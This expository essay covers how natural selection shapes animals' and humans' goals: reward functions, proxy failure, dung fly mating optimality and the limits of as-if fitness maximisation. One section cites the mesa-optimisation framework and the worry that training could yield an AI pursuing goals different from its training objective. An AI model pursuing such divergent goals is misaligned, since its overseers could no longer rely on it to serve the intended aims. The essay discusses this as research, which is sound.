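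E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

Here Δ is the true difference in the chance of success between accepting and rejecting, and δ is the animal's estimate of it. The equation means that the animal should be indifferent between accepting and rejecting exactly when an observer who knew how reliable the animal's impressions were would consider them equally good. If the animal's estimates are already right at that point, the best y is zero, and a desire for success is enough.

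In one of their examples, the animal sees its true chance of success if it eats, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its chance if it doesn't eat is always 1/3, but its impression of that chance is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. An animal that wants only success eats whenever eating looks more likely to succeed, and it succeeds 50% of the time. The best pleasure to add to eating is y = 1/3, which raises the success rate to 52.5%. An animal that knew the true value of 1/3 would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the added pleasure closes a little under half of the gap.

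In this model, the pleasure of eating corrects an error rather than measuring how valuable eating is. People need no separate desire for courtship, for example, if they like sex and know that courtship can lead to it. Conversely, an urge should be almost irresistible where a person's judgement hardly ever contains useful information. Samuelson and Swinkels give the examples of blinking and of coughing after swallowing a drink the wrong way.

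Samuelson and Swinkels explain temptation similarly. Suppose hunters could usually tell when a hunt was too dangerous, but could not tell whether a famine would come next year. They should then have trusted their judgement more about hunting than about refusing food. A strong liking for meat would have sent them on hunts that were too dangerous, and a weak one would have made them refuse meat in front of them. A moderate liking, combined with discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten, would have avoided both mistakes. This would explain why people put the cashews away before dinner. The explanation predicts that temptation should depend on how reliable people's judgement was in ancestral conditions. Samuelson and Swinkels support it with everyday examples, but testing it would require independent evidence of that reliability.

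One might suspect that these results depend on the animal's clumsy reasoning. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, therefore let the animal reason perfectly from its own observations and deprive it only of what its ancestors' history could have told it. Suppose fitness falls with the square of the distance between the amount of a food that an animal eats, x, and the ideal amount. Ancestral history points to 10 units, the animal's own observations point to 4, and the historical information is three times as precise. The best choice is the weighted average:

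0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5

An animal that wants only fitness and has only its own observations to go on eats 4 units. But if its utility is its fitness minus 3(x − 10)², where x is the number of units it eats, it eats 8.5. In general, the extra term has weight λ/(1 − λ), where λ is history's share of the total precision. The animal doesn't need to know the history, because the history has shaped what it likes.

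The model shows that fitness alone is generally not the best goal for an animal with incomplete information. It does not show that an animal's goals should exclude fitness, which still appears in this utility function. Rayo and Robson point out that one can also write the same function without a separate term for fitness, because fitness depends on the animal's action and its circumstances.

Rayo and Robson illustrate the weighting with a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although Rayo and Robson consider the rivers more dangerous overall because hikers meet so many of them. People rarely have a good reason to approach a bear, so a strong inherited fear of large carnivores does them little harm. They often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether a crossing is safe depends on local conditions they can judge. This is an anecdote, but it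 shows why the strength of a fear may not match the size of the danger.

### Why satisfaction is relative and does not last

Even an animal with the right goals can misjudge its options if they feel too similar. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) treats happiness as a tool for comparing options. In the model, happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and the animal cannot distinguish options whose expected happiness differs by less than some threshold.

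Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a forager can't notice differences smaller than 0.05. It can visit trees that yield 100 pieces of fruit on average or trees that yield 95, and each harvest is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 1,000 pieces, expected happiness would differ by only 0.005 between the two kinds of tree, too little for the forager to tell which was better. If happiness were instead 0 for harvests below 100 and 1 for those of 100 or more, expected happiness would be 0.5 at the better trees and 0.31 at the worse ones, a difference the forager would easily notice.

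Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions, a single step of this kind is the best shape and should lie near the average harvest from the best choice. The step therefore has to move when conditions change. In a season when the trees yield 200 and 195, a step at 100 would make the forager equally happy with either. If good and bad conditions tend to persist, the last harvest helps to predict the next, so the step should follow it, and the forager gets used to what it has. If droughts affect everyone, the neighbours' harvests show how much of a poor result was due to the weather, so the forager should compare its harvest with theirs.

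The abrupt step is a simplification. If extreme happiness strains the body, the best shape is a smooth S-curve. A forager that understood its own habits might also harvest less today to be more easily pleased tomorrow. That would not work if the step depended on what the forager knew it could have harvested rather than on what it did harvest.

The model explains why satisfaction fades and why people compare themselves with their neighbours, but economists and psychologists had observed both long before. It also assumes that the animal already has goals such as fruit, wealth or health, so it does not explain why the animal pursues these rather than offspring.

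### Simulated animals with different rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward over time. Researchers normally specify the reward themselves. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) instead specified a measure of fitness and searched for the reward function that produced the highest average fitness. They tried many reward functions, letting a simulated animal learn with each one for a lifetime.

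In one experiment, the animal moved around a grid with two boxes. Its fitness was the number of times it ate. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food at once, before it escaped. The reward functions assigned different numbers to combinations of the animal's hunger and the state of the boxes, which could be closed, half-open or open.

In one version, the boxes contained no food during the first half of the animal's life. An animal rewarded only for eating could learn nothing useful in that time. The best reward functions also gave a reward for opening boxes. Animals with these reward functions practised on the empty boxes, so they could already open them when the food arrived, and they ate more over their lifetimes.

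In a second experiment, a simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It could see the worm only when it reached it, and once it ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird built a model of its environment and used it to plan, but the model left out where the last worm had been. Different birds got different amounts of reward for eating and for doing something they had not done in the same place for a long time. Birds with the best mixture of the two ate far more worms than birds rewarded only for eating. The reward for novelty kept them moving between corridors, which made up for their poor memory.

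If the search for the best reward function includes a reward for fitness, the best one can never do worse than the fitness reward, so the important result is how much better it did. The difference came from the learners' limitations. A learner with a perfect model and unlimited computing power would need no reward other than fitness. The simulations also favoured the fitness reward by giving the animals an immediate signal every time their fitness rose. Real animals get no such signal, so fitness is even less likely to be the best reward for them.

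Real animals seem to have similar rewards for exploration. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without a food reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar places instead of eating. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reward for exploring is inherited, not learned by associating exploration with food. A learned association would fade unless food kept following, but the appeal of exploring persists, and children explore very soon after birth.

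### Proxy failure

When an animal can search for ways to reach its goals, it may find ways that no longer help it reproduce. *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) calls this an example of proxy failure, which can occur whenever a system uses a measurable proxy in place of its goal and something is under pressure to raise the proxy. In 1902, for instance, the French authorities in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying people for rat tails. Some people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. In the brain, reward signals are proxies for fitness, and addictive drugs raise them without improving fitness.

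Drug users look for whatever raises the signal, and dealers profit from supplying it. The mayflies that laid their eggs on asphalt were misled only because their environment had changed, since nobody designed roads to attract them. Planning makes the drug users' kind of failure more likely, because an organism that plans can find many more ways of raising a proxy, including ways that no ancestor had.

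*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary by Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), argues that having many goals is a central defence against proxy failure. Each goal is a different proxy for fitness, and an animal that balances them comes closer to maximising fitness than one that pursues a single goal to excess, as in addiction. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, contains separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and the striatum, deeper inside the brain, helps to settle conflicts between goals.

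This is plausible when the proxies fail in different ways. Thirst will eventually interrupt even excessive eating. But diversity offers little protection if one change separates many proxies from fitness at once. With contraception, for example, a couple can satisfy their desires for sex, comfort and status, and for their children to do well, while having only one or two. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues support their view with examples from brains, human groups and game-playing programs, but they do not measure how much a variety of goals protects an animal.

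### Whether humans are a failure or a success of selection

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced terms for cases where one optimiser produces another. The outer or base optimiser searches for a system that scores well on some objective. If that system also searches for ways to reach a goal, it is an inner optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. They used natural selection and humans as an example, and were concerned that training might similarly produce an AI whose goal differed from the training objective. Two later writers on AI use these terms but draw opposite lessons from the human example.

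Nate Soares (2022), in *Humans Aren't Fitness Maximizers*, argues that people care about food, sex, friendship, their children and many other things, some of which contributed to fitness in the past, but not about genetic fitness itself. Someone can love their children without caring how many copies of their genes exist. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives its author as an example. He wants children because he likes them and feels some vague moral obligations around them, but he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. He suggests that the desire for children is another proxy for fitness, perhaps more robust than the desire for sex.

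Jacob Cannell (2023) argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment* that humans are a great success by the measure of natural selection. There are about eight billion people, compared with at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. If the human brain had pursued goals badly at odds with fitness, he reasons, the human population should have collapsed, but it grew enormously.

Soares's claim and Cannell's could both be true, because Soares's is about what people want and Cannell's is about what has happened. People who wanted food, safety and healthy children, and were good at getting them, could multiply without ever wanting to spread their genes. So we can't infer from a large population that people care about fitness, or from their indifference to fitness that their goals were bad for it.

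The low fertility of rich countries is good evidence for Soares's claim, but the claim sets a demanding standard. In most ancestral conditions, a desire for surviving children and grandchildren would have led to much the same behaviour as a desire for fitness. Judging how far human goals have departed from fitness therefore requires considering how close such desires are to it, as well as whether they are identical.

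Cannell measures success by population size, but selection depends only on the ratios between fitnesses. If everyone has twice as many surviving children, the human population grows but no variant makes up a larger share of it. Population size is still one reasonable measure of success, because a larger population carries more copies of human alleles, but it did not determine which of those alleles spread.

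Falling fertility weakens any inference from past growth to future growth, but it does not yet refute Cannell. In the United Nations' 2024 medium projection, the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and even a long decline from there would leave far more people than there were before farming.

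## Describing organisms as if they maximised fitness

Biologists often predict an organism's behaviour by asking what it would do if it chose whatever most raised its fitness. Organisms do not choose this way, and biologists who use this method, called as-if maximisation, are not claiming that organisms have that aim. When the method works, it is because selection has removed variants that reproduced less, leaving behaviour that resembles the choices of an agent trying to reproduce as much as possible.

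Game theory began as a theory of rational players, but it also predicts what some insects do. The economist Ken Binmore, quoted in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit 2021), concluded that rationality cannot be so crucial to the theory, since insects hardly think at all. A strategy in game theory is only a rule for what to do in each situation. Its mathematical description does not show whether the rule came from genetic evolution, learning, reasoning or the advice of an astrologer (Hammerstein 2006, *The Strategic View of Biological Agents*).

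### How long a dung fly should mate

Yellow dung flies mate and lay their eggs at fresh cattle droppings, where males greatly outnumber females. A female almost always arrives with sperm from earlier matings. While a new male copulates with her, his sperm gradually displaces that of earlier males, so he fertilises more of her eggs the longer he stays, but each extra minute adds fewer eggs than the last. Afterwards he guards her while she lays, then looks for another female, so copulating for longer delays his next mating.

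The zoologist Geoff Parker, who began studying the flies in the 1960s, calculated how long a male should stay. Let t be the copulation time and s the time it takes to find and guard a female. If the male fertilises a share 1 − exp(−ct) of her eggs, where c measures how fast he displaces the other sperm, his average rate over the whole cycle is

rate = (1 − exp(−ct)) / (s + t)

He should leave when one more minute would bring him less than this average. The ecologist Eric Charnov proved the general rule in 1976 for animals that feed in one patch after another, and called it the marginal value theorem. For the dung fly's curve, the best time satisfies

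exp(ct) = 1 + c(s + t)

Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, put ct at about 2.2 for real matings, so the last male fertilises 89% of the eggs. Matings last about 36 minutes on average, so c is 2.2/36, or 0.061 per minute. In Parker's field data, s is about 156 minutes. With these values, the best mating time is 42 minutes.

| Copulation time | Share of eggs fertilised | Share of a clutch per hour of the whole cycle |
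|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 71% | 24.0% |
| 36 minutes (observed) | 89% | 27.8% |
| 42 minutes (predicted) | 92% | 28.0% |
| 60 minutes | 97% | 27.1% |

*Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) gives the same figures, 42 minutes predicted and around 36 observed. Textbooks often give the prediction as 41.

### What the gap may mean

A male who leaves after 36 minutes loses only 0.7% of the best possible rate, so selection against leaving early is weak. But if nothing else affected fitness, a type with that advantage would still go from 1% of the population to half in about 700 generations. Weak selection therefore explains the gap only if conditions have kept changing or something else opposes longer matings.

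The measurements may also be slightly inaccurate. Simmons and colleagues put the last male's average share of the eggs nearer 80% than 89%. If a male fertilised only 80% of the eggs after copulating for 36 minutes, the same equation would give a best time of 52 minutes. If males needed 95 minutes to find and guard a female instead of 156, the best time would be exactly the observed 36. Because these inputs are so uncertain, a six-minute difference is weak evidence that the flies fall short of the optimum, and the close agreement is also less impressive than it looks.

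Better evidence comes from how copulation time varies. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to secure a female, so the model predicts that they copulate for longer, and they do. An early version predicted times much too long for the smallest males. It assumed that incoming sperm pushed rival sperm directly out of the female's storage organs. Dissections and labelled sperm then showed that sperm first enters another chamber, from which the female moves it into storage. A simulation that included this step matched the observed times for males of all natural sizes. A later model also predicted how much longer males stay with larger females, which carry more eggs.

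Critics of such work suspect that biologists assume a trait is optimal and keep adjusting the model until it fits. In *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober write that advocates deny assuming optimality but admit assuming that the trait has an adaptive explanation. The suspicion is reasonable in general, but in this case the crucial revision rested on anatomical evidence that biologists could have found without any model of optimal mating.

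When biologists treat a male as a maximiser, their prediction depends on what they assume he maximises and over what period. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* presents a model in which males do as well as possible over a whole day, given their sperm reserves, the time of day and how often they meet females. The model predicts longer copulation for larger males, the opposite of what Simmons and colleagues report.

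The biologist also has to decide what the male can detect. A virgin carries no rival sperm to displace, so the best copulation with her would last only about 11 minutes. Males nevertheless stay just as long with virgins as with other females, apparently because they cannot tell the difference. Only about 3% of the females that arrive at droppings are virgins, so a male loses very little by treating all females alike.

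The best duration for the male is 42 minutes, but a female who arrives ready to lay already has enough sperm and could finish laying in 16. Parker calculated that at average densities she still saves about 50 minutes per visit by accepting males, because fighting them off takes even longer. She would save more time if males left her alone, but she cannot make them do so.

### The phenotypic gambit

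Parker's model contains no genes. He compared copulation times by how many eggs they let a male fertilise, and assumed that the best one would prevail. Grafen named this approach the phenotypic gambit in 1984. The biologist proceeds as if each behaviour had its own allele, parents passed their behaviour straight to their offspring, and mutation had given every option a chance to spread. As a chess player gives up a piece in the hope of a better position, the biologist gives up genetic detail to get a prediction without knowing the genes.

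The gambit pays off only under certain conditions:

- **Available variation.** Some flies must have inherited a tendency to stay for something close to the best time, or selection has nothing to favour.
- **A stable environment.** The trade-off must have stayed similar for long enough. If droppings or females recently became scarcer, the flies may still be following a rule that suited shorter searches.
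- **Inheritance that does not block the best option.** The gambit would predict that everyone in a malarial region ends up with the fittest phenotype, but people with one sickle-cell allele do not breed true.
- **Little conflict among genes.** An allele that spreads by harming its carriers can pull a trait away from what is best for the organism.

Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, argues that predictions from phenotypes alone are not robust even in the long term, when new mutations might have removed genetic obstacles. In evolutionary game theory, the way genotypes produce phenotypes can qualitatively change the course of evolution.

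In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Grafen set out to justify, in general, describing organisms as if they maximised fitness. The links he later proved between natural selection and fitness maximisation do not show that populations reach the optimum, so biologists still have to check the phenotypic gambit trait by trait.

### Organisms as agents, and Mother Nature

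In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's term "agential thinking" for the practice of describing evolved things as having goals and strategies. He distinguishes two types. One treats an organism as the agent, as when a botanist describes a cactus as growing spines to keep herbivores away. The other treats natural selection as the agent, a "Mother Nature" who picks the best traits and discards the rest. Okasha defends agential thinking about organisms, within limits, but thinks talk of Mother Nature often causes confusion.

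In the helping game, animals that refuse to help behave like agents pursuing their own fitness. Natural selection favours them even though this makes the population less fit, so it cannot be described as an agent trying to make the population fit.

Okasha holds that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose. Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness, so that they complement one another. Similarly, we can explain someone's actions by what they want only if their wants are reasonably coherent.

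Wilson objects that if unity had to be complete, hardly any organism would qualify as an agent, since most carry some genes that work against the rest. Okasha does not require complete unity, but Wilson argues that this makes it less clear when a biologist should stop treating the organism as the agent. Wilson's example is the red fire ant. Workers with a certain allele kill queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell. One can describe the allele as eliminating its competitor, but the attack is also the behaviour of a whole ant, so the ant could also be treated as the agent.

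We can decide whether to treat the organism or the allele as the agent by comparing what each predicts. An ant trying to maximise her own inclusive fitness would have no obvious reason to kill a queen over a single gene, but an agent trying to copy an allele of that gene would. If so, we can predict the killing only by asking what the allele would choose. When both approaches give the same prediction, we lose nothing by treating the organism as the agent.

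### Gardner's defence

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner thinks that Okasha worries too much about whether organisms resemble agents. *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner, 2019) argues that scientific concepts are justified by their usefulness. Population biologists who study rabbits allow for fractions of a rabbit, and physicists use point masses, although neither exists. Similarly, thinking of organisms as agents helps biologists notice patterns and derive testable predictions. Gardner adds that people find many logical problems much easier when the problems involve agents with goals, though he cites no experiments.

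Gardner also separates the claim that 42 minutes is the optimal copulation time for dung flies from the claim that the flies copulate for that long. Critics often merge the two. He thinks no trait is ever exactly at its optimum. An optimum is still useful for predicting differences, such as longer matings for smaller males.

According to Gardner, a trait can have an optimum only relative to some agent's goal. The dung fly equation has a maximum whether or not anyone imagines an agent, but a biologist has to choose which quantity to maximise, and the rival dung fly models show how much depends on that choice. Biologists who ask whose goal it is, and what the goal is, have to make the choice explicit.

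Sometimes more than one entity can be treated as the agent. A white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium can count as an agent promoting its own inclusive fitness or as part of the whole body's defence. The body's cells are genetically almost identical, so both descriptions lead to the same predictions, and Gardner accepts both.

Gardner is less convincing when he argues that Fisher's fundamental theorem identifies the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its goal. The theorem does not mention agents, and Veit reports Okasha's reply that Gardner was reading his own "agenda" into Fisher. The usefulness of describing organisms as if they maximised fitness has to be shown by the predictions it produces, which is the standard Gardner himself proposes.

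### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to illustrate three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one would work out the next move from the state of every circuit and the laws of physics, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one assumes that the program works as intended and follows its instructions. From the intentional stance, which a human opponent has little choice but to adopt, one treats the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and expects it to make the best move.

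Parker took something like the intentional stance towards the dung fly when he asked how long a male should copulate. A study of the nerves that end copulation and the cues they respond to would take the design stance, with selection in place of a designer. The intentional stance requires less knowledge of the mechanism, but it fails when the mechanism responds to the wrong thing, as when male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles.

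Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires, in the only sense those words have. As-if maximisation does not require this claim, so a biologist can use Parker's model without accepting it. Veit, who has applied the intentional stance in his own work, writes that Okasha's book made him fear that the stance may sometimes mislead people about evolution.

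### The chess-program objection

Some critics reply that organisms can be both adaptation-executers and fitness maximisers, because the first description explains how their behaviour comes about and the second explains why. Deep Blue played to win at chess by executing instructions, and these critics argue that organisms likewise maximise fitness by executing adaptations.

The comparison leaves out part of Deep Blue's instructions. Besides making it search ahead and score positions, they defined checkmate and ranked it above everything else. Deep Blue normally protected its queen, because losing it usually leads to defeat, but it would give the queen up if it found a forced checkmate. Keeping the queen was a proxy for winning, and the program abandoned it when the search showed that the two conflicted. A man who declines to donate sperm, although he knows it would give him more children,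 is still following a proxy for fitness.

Most organisms are more like a chess program that looks up its moves in a table. Programmers can compute the best move for every position that has only a few pieces by working backwards from checkmate. A program that reads the table then plays these endings perfectly without representing checkmate. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, the table reader would keep making the old moves. Deep Blue would search for new ones once its programmers changed its definition of winning and the scores based on it. Nobody has found a comparable definition of fitness in a mayfly or a goose.

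Defenders of the objection can answer that organisms maximise *expected* fitness and that their expectations are sometimes wrong. Deep Blue also misjudged positions, but an engineer could read its numerical estimates and compare them with the result of the game. As far as anyone knows, a mayfly that lays its eggs on asphalt has no estimate of its future descendants that could be wrong. If "expectation" instead means whatever belief would make the behaviour sensible, then the claim fits every possible behaviour and so predicts nothing. For example, a couple who decide against having children would also be maximising expected fitness, given a strange enough belief.

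In a theorem published in the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some quantity. That quantity could be fitness, but it could equally be sweetness or the number of stamps in a collection, so the theorem does not support the objection either.

The objection is still right that an animal can both execute adaptations and maximise fitness. An animal that aimed at fitness would have to do so through inherited mechanisms, so finding such a mechanism does not show that the animal lacks that aim.

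A proximate explanation also does not replace an ultimate one. If physiologists traced every nerve involved in ending a dung fly's copulation, they would still need something like Parker's calculation to explain why selection has not favoured males that stop after ten minutes.

The comparison with Deep Blue fits best when an animal plans, because the animal then searches for ways to reach a goal that its brain represents. However, that goal is something like dinner rather than fitness.

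## Errors that come from confusing the process with the organism

When Parker asked how long a male dung fly should copulate, he did not suppose that the fly wanted descendants. The difference between what selection favours and what an animal wants is harder to remember when the animal is human, or when the explanation covers millions of years. People may infer a hidden motive from a history of selection, or expect a mechanism to adjust when its effect on fitness changes. They may also mistake an explanation of why a trait evolved for an explanation of how it works, assume that selection can plan as an animal can, or treat what selection favoured as a guide to what people should want.

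### Hidden motives

In 1995 the psychologist David Buss described what he called the "sociobiological fallacy", the mistake of treating a theory about the origin of psychological mechanisms as a theory about their content. For example, one might argue that because parents who loved their children left more descendants, parents love their children in order to leave descendants. The premise is plausible, but it describes the effects of love in earlier generations and doesn't show what parents aim at today.

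In 1974 the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that an evolutionary view of society leaves no room for genuine charity, and wrote, "Scratch an 'altruist,' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." A hypocrite professes one motive and acts on another, so it would be evidence of hypocrisy if someone stopped helping whenever nobody was watching. The fact that helping raised the inclusive fitness of a person's ancestors doesn't show that the person is a hypocrite, because sincere concern for others could have raised it just as well.

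*An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, from Read the Sequences, gives the example of someone in a supermarket accusing a grocery bagger of seeing correctly only to maximise inclusive fitness. Eyesight evolved just as parental love did, yet nobody suspects an ulterior motive behind it. Parents can love their children for the children's own sake, and selection explains why people capable of such love exist. Some parents have other motives, such as wanting an heir for the farm, but showing this requires evidence about those parents, not their ancestors.

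Selection can make an allele universal only if the allele has the same useful effect across large areas and many generations, as Tooby and Cosmides (2005) point out in *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*. If parental love evolved this way, parents' feelings should fit ancestral conditions better than modern ones where the two differ.

### Grief for children of different ages

Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang published a study in 1989 that bears on this prediction. They compared the grief people expect parents to feel for children of different ages with the children's reproductive value, which is the number of offspring an individual of a given age can still expect to have. In a population of constant size, reproductive value at age x is

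v(x) = Σ l(y)·m(y) / l(x)

Here l(x) is the share of newborns who survive to age x, m(y) is the average number of children people have at age y, and the sum covers all ages from x onwards.

Reproductive value rises during childhood because a child who has survived the dangerous early years is more likely than a newborn to become a parent. If half of all newborns die before they are 15 and the survivors have four children each on average, the expected number of children is two for a newborn and four for a fifteen-year-old. In modern Canada, about 99% of newborns reach 15, so the expected number rises by only about 1% between birth and that age. In both populations, reproductive value falls once people start having children, because it includes only future children.

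The researchers asked Canadian adults to imagine that two sons, or two daughters, of different ages had died in a car accident, and to judge which death would cause a parent more grief. They used ten ages, from one day to 50 years. A scaling method devised by the psychologist Louis Thurstone converts these choices into a score for each age. The more evenly the raters split between two children, the closer the scores for their ages.

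Expected grief rose until just before adolescence and then began to fall. According to Read the Sequences, which quotes Robert Wright's account of the study in *The Moral Animal* (1994), expected grief had a correlation of 0.64 with reproductive value among Canadians and 0.92 with reproductive value among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari. Squaring these correlations shows that !Kung reproductive value accounts for 85% of the variation in expected grief between ages, and Canadian reproductive value for 41%.

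If the raters had been estimating, even unconsciously, how many grandchildren each child would produce in Canada, their answers should have followed the Canadian values more closely. They could have been using figures that suited hunter-gatherers. But a calculation whose figures stay the same after child mortality has fallen almost to zero is hard to distinguish from an inherited response to a child's age, and it does not track the child's present contribution to fitness.

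The evidence for such an inherited response is weaker than the correlation of 0.92 suggests. Accounts of the study give the number of raters as 221 or 436, but either way the correlation is calculated from only ten ages. More raters make each score more precise but don't add ages. Even if the ten ages were independent data points, the 95% confidence intervals would run from 0.69 to 0.98 for the !Kung and from 0.02 to 0.90 for the Canadians. But they are not independent, since grief for a child of one probably resembles grief for a child of two. Any two smooth curves that rise in childhood and fall in adulthood will be strongly correlated. Parents might grieve more for a ten-year-old than for a baby because they have known the child longer, and less for a son of 30 because he has left home. That would produce a similar curve without any mechanism specifically fitted to reproductive value.

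The raters also imagined another parent's grief, so their answers may partly reflect shared beliefs about which deaths are most tragic. Read the Sequences defends using imagined grief because dread of losing a child leads parents to protect it, whereas grief comes too late to save it. This is a good reason to use imagined grief, but it doesn't justify asking raters to imagine someone else's. Littlefield and Rushton (1986), in *When a child dies*, avoided both problems by studying 263 bereaved parents. However, parents who lose a baby differ from parents who lose a teenager in many ways besides the child's age.

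Reproductive value also leaves out how much food and care a child still needs. A baby needs many more years of both than a ten-year-old does, and selection on parents should depend on that too. The !Kung, one group in the Kalahari, also may not represent human ancestors in general. Tooby and Cosmides explain that the anthropologists who organised the fieldwork among the !Kung wanted to combine their data with data on other hunter-gatherers.

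A better test would be to ask the same questions in several societies with different rates of child mortality. If grief matched each society's own mortality, the study's result would look like a coincidence. If the curve were the same everywhere, an inherited curve would be more plausible. The study is better evidence against the idea that people are calculating fitness now than for any particular mechanism that evolved instead.

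### Expecting a mechanism to correct itself

Read the Sequences uses the example of a Phillips screwdriver to argue against the idea that a thing contains its own purpose. The purpose of turning screws was in the designer's mind, so the screwdriver does not change shape when someone tries it on a flat-head screw. Similarly, an inherited mechanism keeps working the same way when its effect on fitness reverses, unless it responds to something that has also changed.

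People have expected this kind of correction from appetite. In the 1920s and 1930s the paediatrician Clara Davis let 15 young children choose all their own food, some of them for years. They ate strange combinations but grew up healthy. One boy with rickets, a bone disease caused by a lack of vitamin D, drank cod liver oil of his own accord until he recovered. Many readers concluded that appetite guides children to the nutrients they need, so children left to themselves will eat well.

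Davis did not draw this conclusion. The 34 simple foods she offered the children included no sugar or sweetened dishes, so almost any mixture they liked would have nourished them. The same tastes could lead to a poor diet if the choice included sweets. She hoped to repeat the experiment with processed foods, but lost her funding in the Depression.

Selection has given animals ways to detect and correct some mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which rats avoided a food after it had made them nauseous, but could not learn to connect nausea with a sound or a light. In the wild, bad food often causes nausea, and lights hardly ever do. A rat can therefore learn to avoid a new poison if it is in food and makes the rat feel ill, but the rat has no comparable response to having fewer grandchildren.

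Selection may eventually replace a mechanism that has become harmful, if heritable alternatives exist, but the individuals that have the old mechanism keep it.

### Stopping at "for reproductive fitness"

Mammals keep their bodies at a nearly constant temperature, and those that did this well left more offspring. This explains why the ability exists but not how a mammal does it, and the same explanation would apply to a lizard that basks in the sun.

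Nerve cells at the base of the brain, in and near the hypothalamus, respond to the temperature of the blood, and other nerves report the temperature of the skin. When the body is too cold, blood vessels in the skin narrow, the muscles shiver, and many mammals burn a special kind of fat. When it is too warm, the vessels widen and the animal sweats or pants. When physiologists cooled only the hypothalamus in dogs that were otherwise warm, the dogs shivered and their body temperature rose. Nobody could have predicted the sensor's location from the fact that a steady temperature raises fitness.

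Cosmides and Tooby made a similar complaint in 1987 about research on human behaviour. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wrote that many researchers had taken a "wrong turn" by applying evolutionary theory directly to behaviour. Parents do not pass on behaviour itself through their genes, so selection can act on behaviour only through the mechanisms that produce it. Cosmides and Tooby wanted researchers to use the theory to help find those mechanisms.

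Incest avoidance shows why it helps to know the mechanism behind a behaviour as well as its advantage. Children of close relatives are more often ill, so selection favours people who avoid mating with their siblings, but this doesn't explain how people recognise a sibling. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides reported evidence for two cues. An older child responds to seeing its mother care for a newborn, and a younger child, who could not have seen this, responds to years of living together. From these cues we can predict what will happen when siblings grow up apart, or when unrelated children grow up together, as in the kibbutzim, which we could not do from the advantage of avoiding inbreeding alone.

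### Giving selection foresight

In 1881 the biologist August Weismann argued that animals age and die for the good of their species. He wrote that worn-out individuals are useless to the species and even harmful, because they take the place of healthy ones. This assumes part of what he set out to explain, because it starts with old animals that are already worn out. It also treats a future benefit to the species as the reason for a trait, as if selection could favour something that harms individuals now because it will help later generations.

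Peter Medawar and George Williams proposed a better explanation of ageing in the 1950s. Even if animals never aged, predators, accidents and disease would kill many before they reached a late age, so harm that comes late in life affects few individuals and selection against it is weak. Suppose an adult has one offspring a year on average and a 70% chance of surviving from each breeding season to the next. It can expect 3.33 offspring in its life, but only 2.8% of adults live to an eleventh season.

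Suppose that an allele increases reproduction by 5% in each of the first ten seasons and then kills every carrier before the eleventh. Carriers can expect 3.40 offspring, so the allele spreads because of its effects on their own reproduction. Whether their deaths make room for others is irrelevant. In a species where more adults survived each year, the same allele would be less successful and might disappear.

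Read the Sequences points out that even when a designer plans ahead, the future does not act on the past, because the designer has the idea of a screw before the screwdriver exists. Natural selection involves no such idea.

Differences in how long lineages survive do not give natural selection foresight either. Asexual animal lineages seem to die out sooner than sexual ones, which may help to explain why most animal species today are sexual. But past extinctions of asexual lineages cannot explain why sex persists within a species where an asexual female would currently leave more offspring.

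### From what selection favoured to what people should want

The biologist Edward O. Wilson, in *On Human Nature* (1978), suggested that a new ethics should begin by treating the survival of the common pool of human genes as its cardinal value. He observed that sexual reproduction divides a person's genes among many descendants, each of whom carries only a small part. A great-grandchild carries about an eighth. Wilson thought that people who understood this would care more about the pool.

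Someone who learns how natural selection shaped them might decide that the fate of their genes matters, but nothing about inheritance makes this the right response. Someone else could learn the same fact and decide that the fate of their genes does not matter at all. The conclusion that people should care about the gene pool needs a further premise about what is worth caring about, and the history of selection does not supply it. For example, selection has favoured infanticide in some male lions and monkeys, because females whose young have died become fertile again sooner, but hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to approve of infanticide.

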